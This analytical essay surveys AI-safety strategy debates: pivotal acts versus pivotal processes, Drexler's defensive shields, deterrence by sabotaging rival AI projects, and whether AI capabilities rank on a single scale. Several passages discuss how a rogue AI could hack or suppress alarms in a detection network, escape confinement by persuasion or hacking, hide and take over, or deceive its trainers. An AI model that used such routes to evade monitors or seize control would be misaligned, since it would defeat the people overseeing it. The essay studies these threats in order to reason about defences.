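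Engineers will probably be able to design and simulate a defensive shield years before anyone can build it. Drexler sees this as an opportunity, but Peterson and colleagues also see a danger. The same advanced designs would help attackers, and whichever side could build first might strike. Even countries that want peace might attack because they fear that others will. Peterson and colleagues find no simple answer to this. Drexler proposes that rivals deploy defences together, with AI-assisted inspection so that each can check what the others are doing. His scheme depends on the rivals agreeing in time.

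The paper treats civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines with conflicting aims, and wants many AGIs to join it without any one becoming dominant. Drexler, by contrast, sees less need for independent AI agents and would have people direct specialised systems. His approach doesn't rely on a balance between AGIs that might prefer to bargain with one another, as Yudkowsky expects, but it offers less guidance if many people build independent agents anyway.

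The paper recommends replacing old software gradually, much as cities that face earthquakes require owners to strengthen unsafe buildings when they renovate them. This is sensible advice for a threat that develops over decades, but nobody could rebuild the world's computers that way in the six months that Yudkowsky mentioned.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He wants people to develop technologies that protect against attack, from secure software to defences against disease, faster than those that make attack easier. The "d" also stands for decentralised. Drexler focuses mainly on governments deploying defences together on an enormous scale, whereas many separate developers can pursue d/acc without waiting for an agreement.

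Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies this thinking to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development escapes human control within a few years. He objects that the scenario's leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities barely change. If other people also have powerful AI, the attacker faces defences that improve while it prepares. Buterin expects progress to take longer than the scenario does, and he grants that his arguments become more compelling the longer it takes. His argument requires defences only to keep pace with attackers, whereas Drexler wants them in place before strong systems arrive. But if one AI pulled far ahead of the rest in a few weeks, d/acc would have little time to work.

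### Whether focused systems would come in time

One reader of the 2022 thread expected general systems to come first unless focused ones received a hundred times the resources. To explain why focused systems would be harder to build, the reader compared training general systems to breeding animals, and building focused ones to designing an organism from scratch in DNA. People bred farm animals long before they knew anything about genes.

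In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already argued against the comparison's assumption that a system must be narrow to do a narrow task. A translation system works better with broad knowledge of the world, yet it still only translates. His 2024 scheme for writing software likewise starts with a large general language model, which works out what people want and passes parts of the work to specialised models. Money spent on general systems therefore contributes to his plan, which largely removes the hundredfold handicap.

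This reply raises another problem, because a general model that does a bounded task still has its other abilities, and less careful people can give it different tasks. The plan no longer has to wait for a separate technology, but the same model makes dangerous uses possible just as early. The outcome then depends on how long the careful users have the model to themselves and how much they can build in that time.

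### Tools that help both sides

*Reframing Superintelligence* acknowledges that the same AI services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors. This difficulty is clearest in the attack exercises. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders need AI agents that can attack, because they can't otherwise learn how attacks will happen at scale. A criminal with cheap agents can fail at thousands of targets and still make a profit, so small or obscure targets no longer escape attention.

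The paper proposes that defenders confine attacking agents to audited test networks and use what these agents learn to train others that only defend. It also argues that restrictions on access fail in the long run, since even closely held models can leak or be copied. The attacking agents could leak or be copied too, which would give criminals a tool that defenders had carefully trained to attack.

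Some defensive work is less useful to attackers. A list of unfixed flaws helps whoever has it, but a proof that a program is secure gives an attacker no way in. The proof does reveal which assumptions might be worth attacking. If defenders publish proofs and verified programs but keep their attack exercises private, others can benefit without learning how to attack. The balance between offence and defence also depends on many other things, including how quickly people install the improvements.

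### Does reinforcing differ from flipping?

Parts of Drexler's plan would require a great deal of power over other people, although he contrasted it with flipping the table. A note in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* says that defensive systems on a massive scale, combined with inspection, could neutralise existing offensive weapons and prevent the deployment of new ones. The 2017 paper describes its shield as creating an effective monopoly of force. A government that relies on nuclear missiles to deter attack would not regard a rival's shield as harmless, especially if the rival kept missiles of its own.

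If people reinforced defences so well that no AI could destroy the world, nobody could build one that did. Judged by outcome alone, that success would count as pivotal. Reinforcing defences would therefore have to differ from a pivotal act in how people reach the outcome, and above all in whether they act against others who have not agreed.

By that test, the measures in Drexler's plan vary widely. A company that installs a verified kernel on its own computers takes nothing from anyone except would-be intruders. A country that refuses to sell advanced chips abroad limits what other countries can build but leaves what they already have alone. Sabotage goes further and is openly coercive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, which restricts an adversary's resources just as a verified kernel does.

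Drexler hopes to rely on shared interests instead. His argument uses logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. If two equal powers expanded their combined wealth a thousandfold and shared it equally, each would gain about ten doublings. A power that seized 90 percent would gain less than one extra doubling. If the loser simply stayed at its present wealth, a power would need better than a 92 percent chance of winning for the attempt to be worthwhile. In a war between nuclear powers, the loser could fare far worse. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that nobody can be that confident of winning, because no competitor can predict how fast AI will advance or what its rivals have developed.

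This is a reason for governments to prefer agreement, but it assumes that they care mainly about wealth. It applies less to a government that fears an attack more than it values prosperity, and not at all to a misaligned AI that wants everything. For reluctant governments, Drexler proposed in 2025 what he called coercive cooperation, which uses pressure to overcome obstacles to a mutually beneficial deal rather than to extract concessions. He relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warning someone of natural consequences and threatening punishment. In practice, a government that faces a rival's growing arsenal may find it hard to tell a warning from a threat.

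The better the defences are, the less coercion the plan needs. If banks, power grids and laboratories could withstand attack by any AI, people would have much less reason to control who owns the chips. Each weakness that defenders cannot fix gives them a reason to watch, restrict or disarm whoever might exploit it, which makes the plan harder to distinguish from the kind of act Yudkowsky had in mind.

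## The view that many actors can lower the risk by steps

Drexler's plan begins to look like a pivotal act when one party forces it on the others. Critch thinks it matters a great deal who carries out a world-changing plan. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) defines a pivotal outcome as a change large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Critch calls the work a pivotal act if one institution brings about the change alone, and a pivotal process if many institutions each do a part.

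Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody has to run a dangerous system, while Critch concluded that no single laboratory should attempt a pivotal act.

If a laboratory intends to burn all the world's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, so they will hurry to carry out their own version first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to break property laws and cross national borders to damage other companies. Its chief executive would have reason to worry that someone willing to do that for the greater good might also steal the AI on a thumb drive. The intention alone causes all this harm, long before the laboratory has an AI capable of the act.

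Critch wrote about institutions, but dividing the work would also change what each AI has to do. A company could use one system to find flaws in satellite software while a government used another to plan inspections. Neither system would need to be able to change the world by itself. Together, the institutions would still need a lot of power, but much of it could come from the laws, budgets and police forces they already have.

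Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters is ready to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. The emitters use electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that damage electronics. Several states and companies design, build and install them in their own territories. Critch asked readers to assume that this would be enough, because he wanted to discuss how people might achieve it. He thought a process would be safer than an act because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody would seem to be seizing control. He did not predict that humanity would manage the coordination.

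Yudkowsky asked in the comments what "way more secure" meant. He also asked how the world dictatorship that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and argued that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

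This is a fair criticism of the example. A rogue AI needs only one country with large data centres outside the network, so the members must either accept the gap or force that country to join. Another commenter thought the emitters would probably rely on explosives, in which case an American system that detected a rogue AI in Russia would, in effect, fire a missile at Russia. Critch's points about fear and staffing still hold, but they show only that a process is preferable if one is available. A further commenter noted that a world in which nobody else has the hardware for an AGI is clearly safe from AGI, but that it is unclear whether any process could bring it about.

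Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but objected to stigmatising pivotal acts. He argued that every extra participant adds delays and ways to fail, and that delay hurts careful laboratories most, which he expects to be slower than their rivals anyway. He also distinguished between causing no harm and preventing it. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from the tests themselves, but the lack of testing did much more harm. If anything saves the future, he thought there was about a 2 to 5 percent chance that it would be a pivotal process. One opponent gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

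That opponent thought they disagreed mainly about whether change comes smoothly or in jumps, and about how likely disaster is by default. The default risk affects how much small steps can help. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent a year, the world has about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years. Halving the annual risk raises that chance to about 60 percent, a large gain even if no single measure was pivotal. If the annual risk is 90 percent, halving it still leaves only about a 0.25 percent chance of getting through ten years. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would therefore see much less value in small steps. Even a moderate annual risk accumulates, so the steps have to keep lowering it.

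### Whether a rogue AI could hack the immune system

Yudkowsky had also asked whether the secure internet would resist RowHammer, an attack on memory chips. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems replied that RowHammer is far less useful than its reputation suggests. The attacker must know the exact hardware and software, get the target to run the attacker's code, and keep that code running undisturbed for minutes or days. The attack also fails against three separate computers that compare results and vote, since it would have to cause the same error in all three at once. Eight years after RowHammer's discovery, dozens of researchers had reproduced it, but the commenter knew of no real attack that had used it.

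The most secure machines run no outside code and accept very few kinds of message. A detector of rogue AI can't be so closed, because it has to examine messages that the rogue AI may have written to attack it. Another commenter argued that attackers could therefore probably hack any such detector. There is too much traffic for people to watch themselves, so software would have to do it, and recognising a rogue AI is so difficult that the software would be large and complicated.

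The engineer answered that security depends on what an attacker can control, and sketched a design:

- Many computers each inspect part of the traffic. They can report only by filling in a short alert with a fixed format.
- A separate, very simple device encrypts the alert and sends it to a central machine, which has no connection to the wider network.
- Each computer also sends the central machine a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so that an attacker can't crash one unnoticed.
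- People review every alert before the system acts on it.

An AI that broke into one of the inspecting computers could raise false alarms or suppress real ones. It would have trouble getting further, but suppressing an alarm might be enough. The engineer pointed out that a detector can also miss a rogue AI without being hacked, so the important question is how often it makes mistakes. Neither commenter was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour.

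Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes at this scale. If it checked ten billion devices once a day and wrongly flagged one in a billion, it would raise ten false alarms a day, and an innocent owner could lose their equipment each time. The other commenter saw no good solution. If the designers make an imprecise detector slower to react, it will miss rogue AIs. If they somehow make it precise and then never update it, it will have to recognise kinds of AI that did not exist when they built it. If they keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates.

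These difficulties are most serious for a system that watches everything and responds with force. More false alarms would be acceptable if the system only disconnected suspicious machines for an hour, and inspectors who visited a few hundred data centres would have much less to examine.

### Christiano's alternatives to a pivotal act

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems might well take control from humanity permanently, that very strong systems would probably follow weak ones quickly, and that governments would find it hard to agree not to build them. But he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the risk without any particular act being pivotal.

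One way to lower the risk is to advance alignment research. To help with this, a weaker system has to do useful intellectual work that people can check. Christiano expected AI to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. He also thinks that in virtually every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He granted that such help doesn't solve the problem. The same systems would speed up work on more powerful AI, so the benefit depends on how much of the extra effort goes into alignment.

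AI systems could also help demonstrate the danger. Researchers might, for example, show in a closed test that a model learns to deceive the people training it. This requires the least ability, since the system only has to misbehave convincingly where it can do no damage. For this to lower the risk, governments and laboratories then have to respond. Christiano expected no strong consensus about the danger until it was already serious, and said that COVID had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge. People who do not want to slow down can also dismiss a laboratory demonstration as artificial.

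His remaining suggestion is that aligned systems consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. He means opportunities nobody has taken yet. Plausible examples are profitable trades, badly protected computers and inventions within easy reach. An AI far more capable than anything else in the world would find many such opportunities and could turn them into money and computing power. If slightly weaker systems had already made the trades, secured the computers and developed the inventions, the stronger AI would have to compete for nearly everything.

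This requires much more of the weaker systems. They have to be nearly as good as the unaligned AI at a wide range of work, and people have to use them throughout the economy. Christiano has said elsewhere that he wants AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as an unaligned AI would, so that people could hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. Such systems would not be passively safe. If they shared a hidden fault, having them in every factory and army would make a takeover easier.

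Bensinger objected that equal ability isn't enough if attackers have the advantage. Christiano expects that advantage to grow gradually, as it does with terrorism. He thinks societies would respond with better protection, then with laws and treaties, and eventually perhaps with a strong world government.

He also answered Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can practise a pivotal act. He wrote that developers will probably train early systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those systems' abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. No single system would then need to make an enormous leap beyond its training.

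Christiano was especially critical of the politics, arguing that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their survival. He admitted that persuading governments to restrict computers by ordinary means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

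### Many owners of aligned AGI

Christiano's approach depends on aligned AI making the world safer as it spreads. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, fears that its spread will make the world more dangerous. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. As more people acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, he thinks someone will eventually order one to hide, grow more capable and take over.

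Herd compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better by cooperating. Players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation because they can punish a betrayal in the next round. Herd thinks the first AGI owner to attack would probably win, so there would be no next round. Better network security might not help, since the AGI could build self-replicating factories underground or even far from Earth and wait until it had a method that worked. Ruthless owners would have an advantage because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

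The danger increases with the number of AGI owners. Herd noted that the world has survived its nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine participants. If each of nine owners had an independent 1 percent chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 9 percent. With a hundred owners, it would be about 63 percent.

A pivotal act could stop the spread, but Herd doubts that the first AGI could carry one out cleanly. If progress is fairly slow, that AGI won't be able to design tiny machines that melt GPUs. It would have to break into other projects' computers, sabotage them, and then monitor the world to prevent new projects. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Herd thinks governments would be more willing than companies to try it, but also more likely to cause escalation.

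One commenter saw a contradiction here, arguing that a pivotal act is itself a first attack and so should be feasible if the first attack wins. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, and that decent owners may put it off until it would be even bloodier or until the worst owner acts first. After the discussion, he concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act despite the risk. He hoped they would instead declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits of their AGI widely. Such a moratorium would resemble Critch's process if several groups carried it out together, but it would rely on strong systems.

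Herd and Christiano disagree about how far a hidden project could outgrow everyone else. Such a project would need energy, materials and machines, and the rest of the world would have far more of all three, which supports Christiano's view. But the rest of the world has to find every hidden project in time, since only one has to succeed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could interfere with dangerous AI projects without help from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scheme of deterrence by sabotage, in which a state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If the scheme works, it undermines Yudkowsky's premise that people cannot stop the other actors without AI, at least where those actors need large data centres.

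*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that present AI projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state making threats would follow an escalation ladder of increasingly severe measures, from covert interference to physical attack. It would mainly aim to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved.

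MAIM divides power among several states, but each act of sabotage would still be a unilateral use of force, with the fear and haste Critch warned about. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They expect states to threaten sabotage anyway, and want those threats to come with clearer warnings and more communication.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI lacks much of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to attack, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. A sabotaged AI project might also move to another data centre, while a nuclear strike almost certainly devastates its target. The saboteur also risks war, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

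Suppose a government thinks that a rival's project has a 20 percent chance of leading to domination, that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing it, and that domination would be half as bad as nuclear war. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below 5 percent. A government that is less sure of the danger, or less sure that sabotage would work, will tolerate even less risk, so its threat of sabotage will be less believable.

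Hendrycks and Khoja say that several of these comparisons miss the point, because MAIM relies on preventing a project rather than punishing anyone. Sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise limit, and give the example of cyberattacks on the American power grid.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, that a state has little reason to give in to the threat, because it would then lose its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja have a weaker answer to this objection, which is that the threat would at least push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. That might slow a determined state without stopping it.

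Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that a few months of delay would be worth much. He adds that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A short delay could still help people finish urgent defensive work or alignment research, but only if they used the time for it.

Sabotage also requires good information about the rival. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors. Anyone who counted only chips and data centres could have missed it. A state might also make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. If both sides fear such an attack, each has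 a reason to strike first.

There may also be little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja report another critic's view that autonomous AI research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections are for it to take months to years.

### Agreements that AI tools could check

Better information would make sabotage less likely and agreements easier to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted inspections. A human inspector who reads a rival's code may pass on its secrets. An AI inspector could examine the code on the rival's premises and report only whether the project complies with the agreement.

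This is a promising job for a weak system, which would have to understand code well but would need no power to act on what it found. But both governments would have to trust it, and each might try to fool it when it examined its own projects. Inspection is easier than detecting rogue AI across the whole internet, because there are fewer places to look and the owners have agreed to it, but it can cover only known sites.

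Location checks on AI chips could help find the others. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. Mowshowitz thought manufacturers could presumably add a location feature, but noted that they had not.

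Arnold worries most that the tools for AI-assisted verification, which did not exist when he wrote, might arrive only after AI had passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on these tools as early but promising. They argue that states will not hurry to build them without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. The same threat also gives states a reason to refuse inspections, because inspectors who learn where the data centres are would know which sites to attack.

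Wildeford and Delaney point out that, even with good tools, the United States may not want to give up a chance at dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, however the technology develops. They do not try to restrict AI progress. Like Drexler, they rely on strengthening defences in advance, but they are mainly concerned with aggression by other states. Their strategy would require far less agreement between rivals than inspections would, but its defences would have to cope with whatever systems unrestricted progress produced.

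## Whether AI systems can be ranked as weak and strong

Yudkowsky, Critch and Christiano disagree about what weak AI systems could achieve, but all three write as if each system had one overall level of power. Drexler does not accept this. In the 2022 thread, he objected that the word "superintelligences" makes intelligence sound like a thing, such as a mind, rather than a property, such as skill at predicting or solving problems. He prefers to speak of systems performing tasks "at a superintelligent level". On this view, what weak systems could do against strong ones depends on which tasks each is weak or strong at.

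### Intelligence as performance on tasks

Drexler gave his reasons in *Reframing Superintelligence*. People have only met high-level intelligence in human minds, so they imagine an advanced AI as a mind too. Even theorists who avoid human psychology usually describe an AI as an agent that chooses actions to reach its goals, and Drexler thinks this description still assumes something like a mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler replied that possible minds of every kind make up only a tiny part of the range of possible intelligent systems.

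He also distinguished learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve them. Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then releasing a fixed version that can work without learning anything more.

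The usual definition of superintelligence, which goes back to I. J. Good in the 1960s, describes a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. This definition covers only what the machine can already do. But a system that learns as it works may start out bad at hacking and become good at it within a week, which a fixed model can't do. Anyone who calls a system weak should therefore say whether it could become stronger while in use.

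Drexler thought a collection of AI services could be generally intelligent even if no single system in it was. He imagined a space of all possible tasks, with each service covering some region of it like a tile. If no service covered a task, other services would build one that did.

### Two systems that nobody can rank

A capability profile lists a system's abilities task by task. Suppose testers give three systems marks out of ten:

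| System | Design | Persuasion | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

C does better than the others at everything, so anyone would call it the strongest. Neither A nor B is better than the other at everything. An engineer who needs a tougher control network for a power grid would choose A. A guard who has to keep one of them confined would worry more about B, which is better at both talking its way out and breaking out.

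B has the higher average, but an average depends on how much each task counts. If persuasion and hacking count equally, A has the higher average when design makes up more than 60 percent of the total, and B does when it makes up less. Neither choice of weights is correct in general.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure gives AI capability a true scale. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is not 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Ratings based on who beats whom measure only the chance of winning. Two equal rating gains might raise a person's chance of outscoring a rival on a mathematics test from 50 to 73 to 88 percent, but they are not two equal gains in mathematical ability. A's three-point lead over B in design might be a small difference or an enormous one. C still ranks first, because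 C stays ahead however the testers space the marks.

This reasoning can be taken too far. A commenter on Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), which discusses Drexler's report, quoted a satirical paper that rejects all predictions of "supersized machines" because nobody can say whether height, weight or volume makes a machine larger than a person. Cranes are still larger than people, because they are ahead on every measure that anyone cares about. Another commenter pointed out that the separate measures matter again if the machine has to fit through a long, human-sized tunnel, which limits its width but not its length. Drexler is looking for a system that is similarly uneven, with a great deal of ability in some areas and little in others.

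A single scale from weak to strong works well enough when abilities rise together. If every system that is better at design is also better at persuasion and hacking, one of any two systems leads on all three, and "weak" and "strong" are convenient shorthand. If the three abilities vary independently, one of two randomly chosen systems leads on all of them only a quarter of the time. With ten independent abilities, this happens in about one in 500 pairs.

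### How closely abilities rise together

Psychologists have long studied the same question in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*. Krakauer applies the same method to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models, as the tests.

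Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the model that scores higher on one of two benchmarks also scores higher on the other about three-quarters of the time.

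Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also fits a curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its index value. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predicted scores match the real ones very well across 39 benchmarks.

In the same article, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for what the index leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Epoch AI included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first sum, called the first component, accounted for about half the variation. All the main benchmarks, from science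 questions and programming to computer-aided design, had similar positive weights in it.

The second component was much smaller than the first, and barely larger than the components Epoch AI got from random numbers. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

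These results support a common factor, but they probably make it look stronger than it is. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks with sparse data over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged six to sixteen because both increase with age, even though no single ability underlies them. Filling in missing scores from similar models probably raises the correlations further. Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are in language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one. The number depends partly on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

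The common factor in Epoch AI's analysis shows that a model good at science questions is probably good at programming too. But none of the benchmarks with large weights measures persuasion, deception or breaking into computers, so the factor is much weaker evidence about whether a system can be good at design and bad at persuasion, the combination that would most help Drexler's plan.

A single scale also works less well when it has to include people, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compared models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall, against 27 percent for the older GPT-4, but close to zero at storing long-term memories, which the overall score does not show. This unevenness matters because whether a system can escape its guards depends on how it compares with them,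 not only on how it compares with other models.

Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores would not show what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be stronger evidence, though they might spend this money even if each purchase improved everything.

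Somebody could build system A in a contingent world but not in a deep one. Even in a contingent world, a company that sells general-purpose models has little reason to leave persuasion at 2 when customers will pay for an 8. Abilities could therefore be separable in principle and still rise together in nearly every system on sale, and people who wanted a system like A would have to build it deliberately.

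### Point 8 and abilities nobody asked for

Yudkowsky expects something close to the deep world. In point 8 of *AGI Ruin*, he says that the algorithms that are best at solving the problems people want an AI to solve, and easiest for training to find, readily generalise to problems people would rather the AI could not solve.

Training reinforces whatever produces good results. One general method is often easier to learn than a long list of special tricks, so training will tend to arrive at the general method first. A system that has learned to find faults in bridge designs by working out what could go wrong may then be able to find faults in a guard's routine. This argument is about what training is likely to produce, so it doesn't rule out systems that rely on special tricks.

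Drexler's wider space of intelligent systems is a good answer to the claim that every intelligent system must be a mind. It does not answer point 8, because a system like A may exist in that space even if every practical training run ends up closer to B or C.

Different episodes in the history of AI support each man's view. Yudkowsky opens his list with AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Its predecessor AlphaGo was also superhuman at Go, but Epoch AI remarks that it made no sense to ask it to do anything else. Language models later learned to predict the next piece of text and soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Training on almost everything people write about seems to produce much broader abilities than training on a board game.

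Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent case, is skilled at hacking, though Anthropic says it did not train the model for this. If so, a dangerous ability came along with abilities the company wanted, as point 8 predicts. But hacking is very close to programming, since both require reading code carefully and noticing what its author overlooked. A good programmer who can't hack would be very unusual. The case therefore strongly supports point 8 for closely related tasks but gives little support for distant ones, such as engineering design and persuasion. The evidence is also the company's own account of its training, not an experiment that varied the training and compared the results.

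Drexler suggested in 2019 that developers could use the pressure of training to remove abilities as well as to add them. Suppose they have a powerful system that they do not trust but that is good at building other AI systems. They would proceed roughly as follows:

- They ask it for a program that can learn many sample tasks, such as translation, theorem proving and spacecraft design.
- They make several versions compete, and favour the shortest program that still learns well.
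- They train copies of the winner, which Drexler calls a learning kernel, on the material for one task each.

Facts about history, geography or human psychology would make the program longer without making it a better learner, so the competition should favor programs that leave them out. The finished systems would then contain only the knowledge in their own training material. For example, a program can play Go better than anyone without having any information that it is playing a game.

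Restricting the training data might keep out unwanted knowledge, but it would not remove the ability to learn it. A kernel that can learn spacecraft design from one set of data could presumably learn persuasion from another, if somebody supplied it. Strategic planning is also on Drexler's list of sample tasks, and a planner that knows nothing about people will not plan well against them. The leading developers do the opposite and train their models on very broad collections of text.

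### How far the forecast of separate services has held

In the 2019 report, Drexler wrote that substantially distinct systems would, or readily could, handle translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, hacking, computer security and military strategy. He called generality "a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. In a talk the year before, he had said that training a single system on everything in the world was not a coherent idea. He asked what the reward could be for a system meant to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

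OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. Predicting text partly provides the coherent objective that Drexler could not see. A model that learns to do it gets practice in both chemistry and Greek from a single task, because people have written about both. It does not learn to play tennis this way, but the task turned out to cover a very large part of what people know.

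Alexander summarised the forecast by saying that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. People now ask the same chatbot about both campaigns and rockets. In a 2023 discussion of the report, one participant argued that Yudkowsky had been the better forecaster. They said the field had ended up with three big laboratories and three big models, and that all copies of a model had the same memories and largely the same values. Another participant replied that GPT-4 was general but still behaved as a bounded service, which did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals.

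That reply was fair in 2023 but has weakened since, as companies have turned the same general models into agents that work for hours at a time. Drexler has acknowledged that language models diverged far from anything he anticipated, though he thinks his abstract model still fits quite well. It fits in one important respect, because developers still mostly train a model first and then release a fixed version. He also had some evidence that labour would be divided inside AI systems. A 2017 translation system contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and the networks specialised without anyone assigning them subjects. But developers trained these networks together as parts of one model, and an operator could not buy them as separate services or switch them off one by one.

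Because the forecast failed, a profile like A's would mean something different in practice. Drexler expected a design service to be bad at persuasion because nobody had taught it to persuade. A general model that works on design today can also persuade, even if its developers have trained it to refuse.

### What "weak" means in "no weak pivotal acts"

People call an AI system weak when it is passively safe, when it is less capable than a later rival, or when it is narrow in scope. A system can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A Go program is narrow and harmless even if it is the best player in the world. A program that could only design lethal viruses would be just as narrow but extremely dangerous. The first AGI might be far less capable than the next one but still able to start a war. The case for Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts depends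 on which meaning of "weak" is used.

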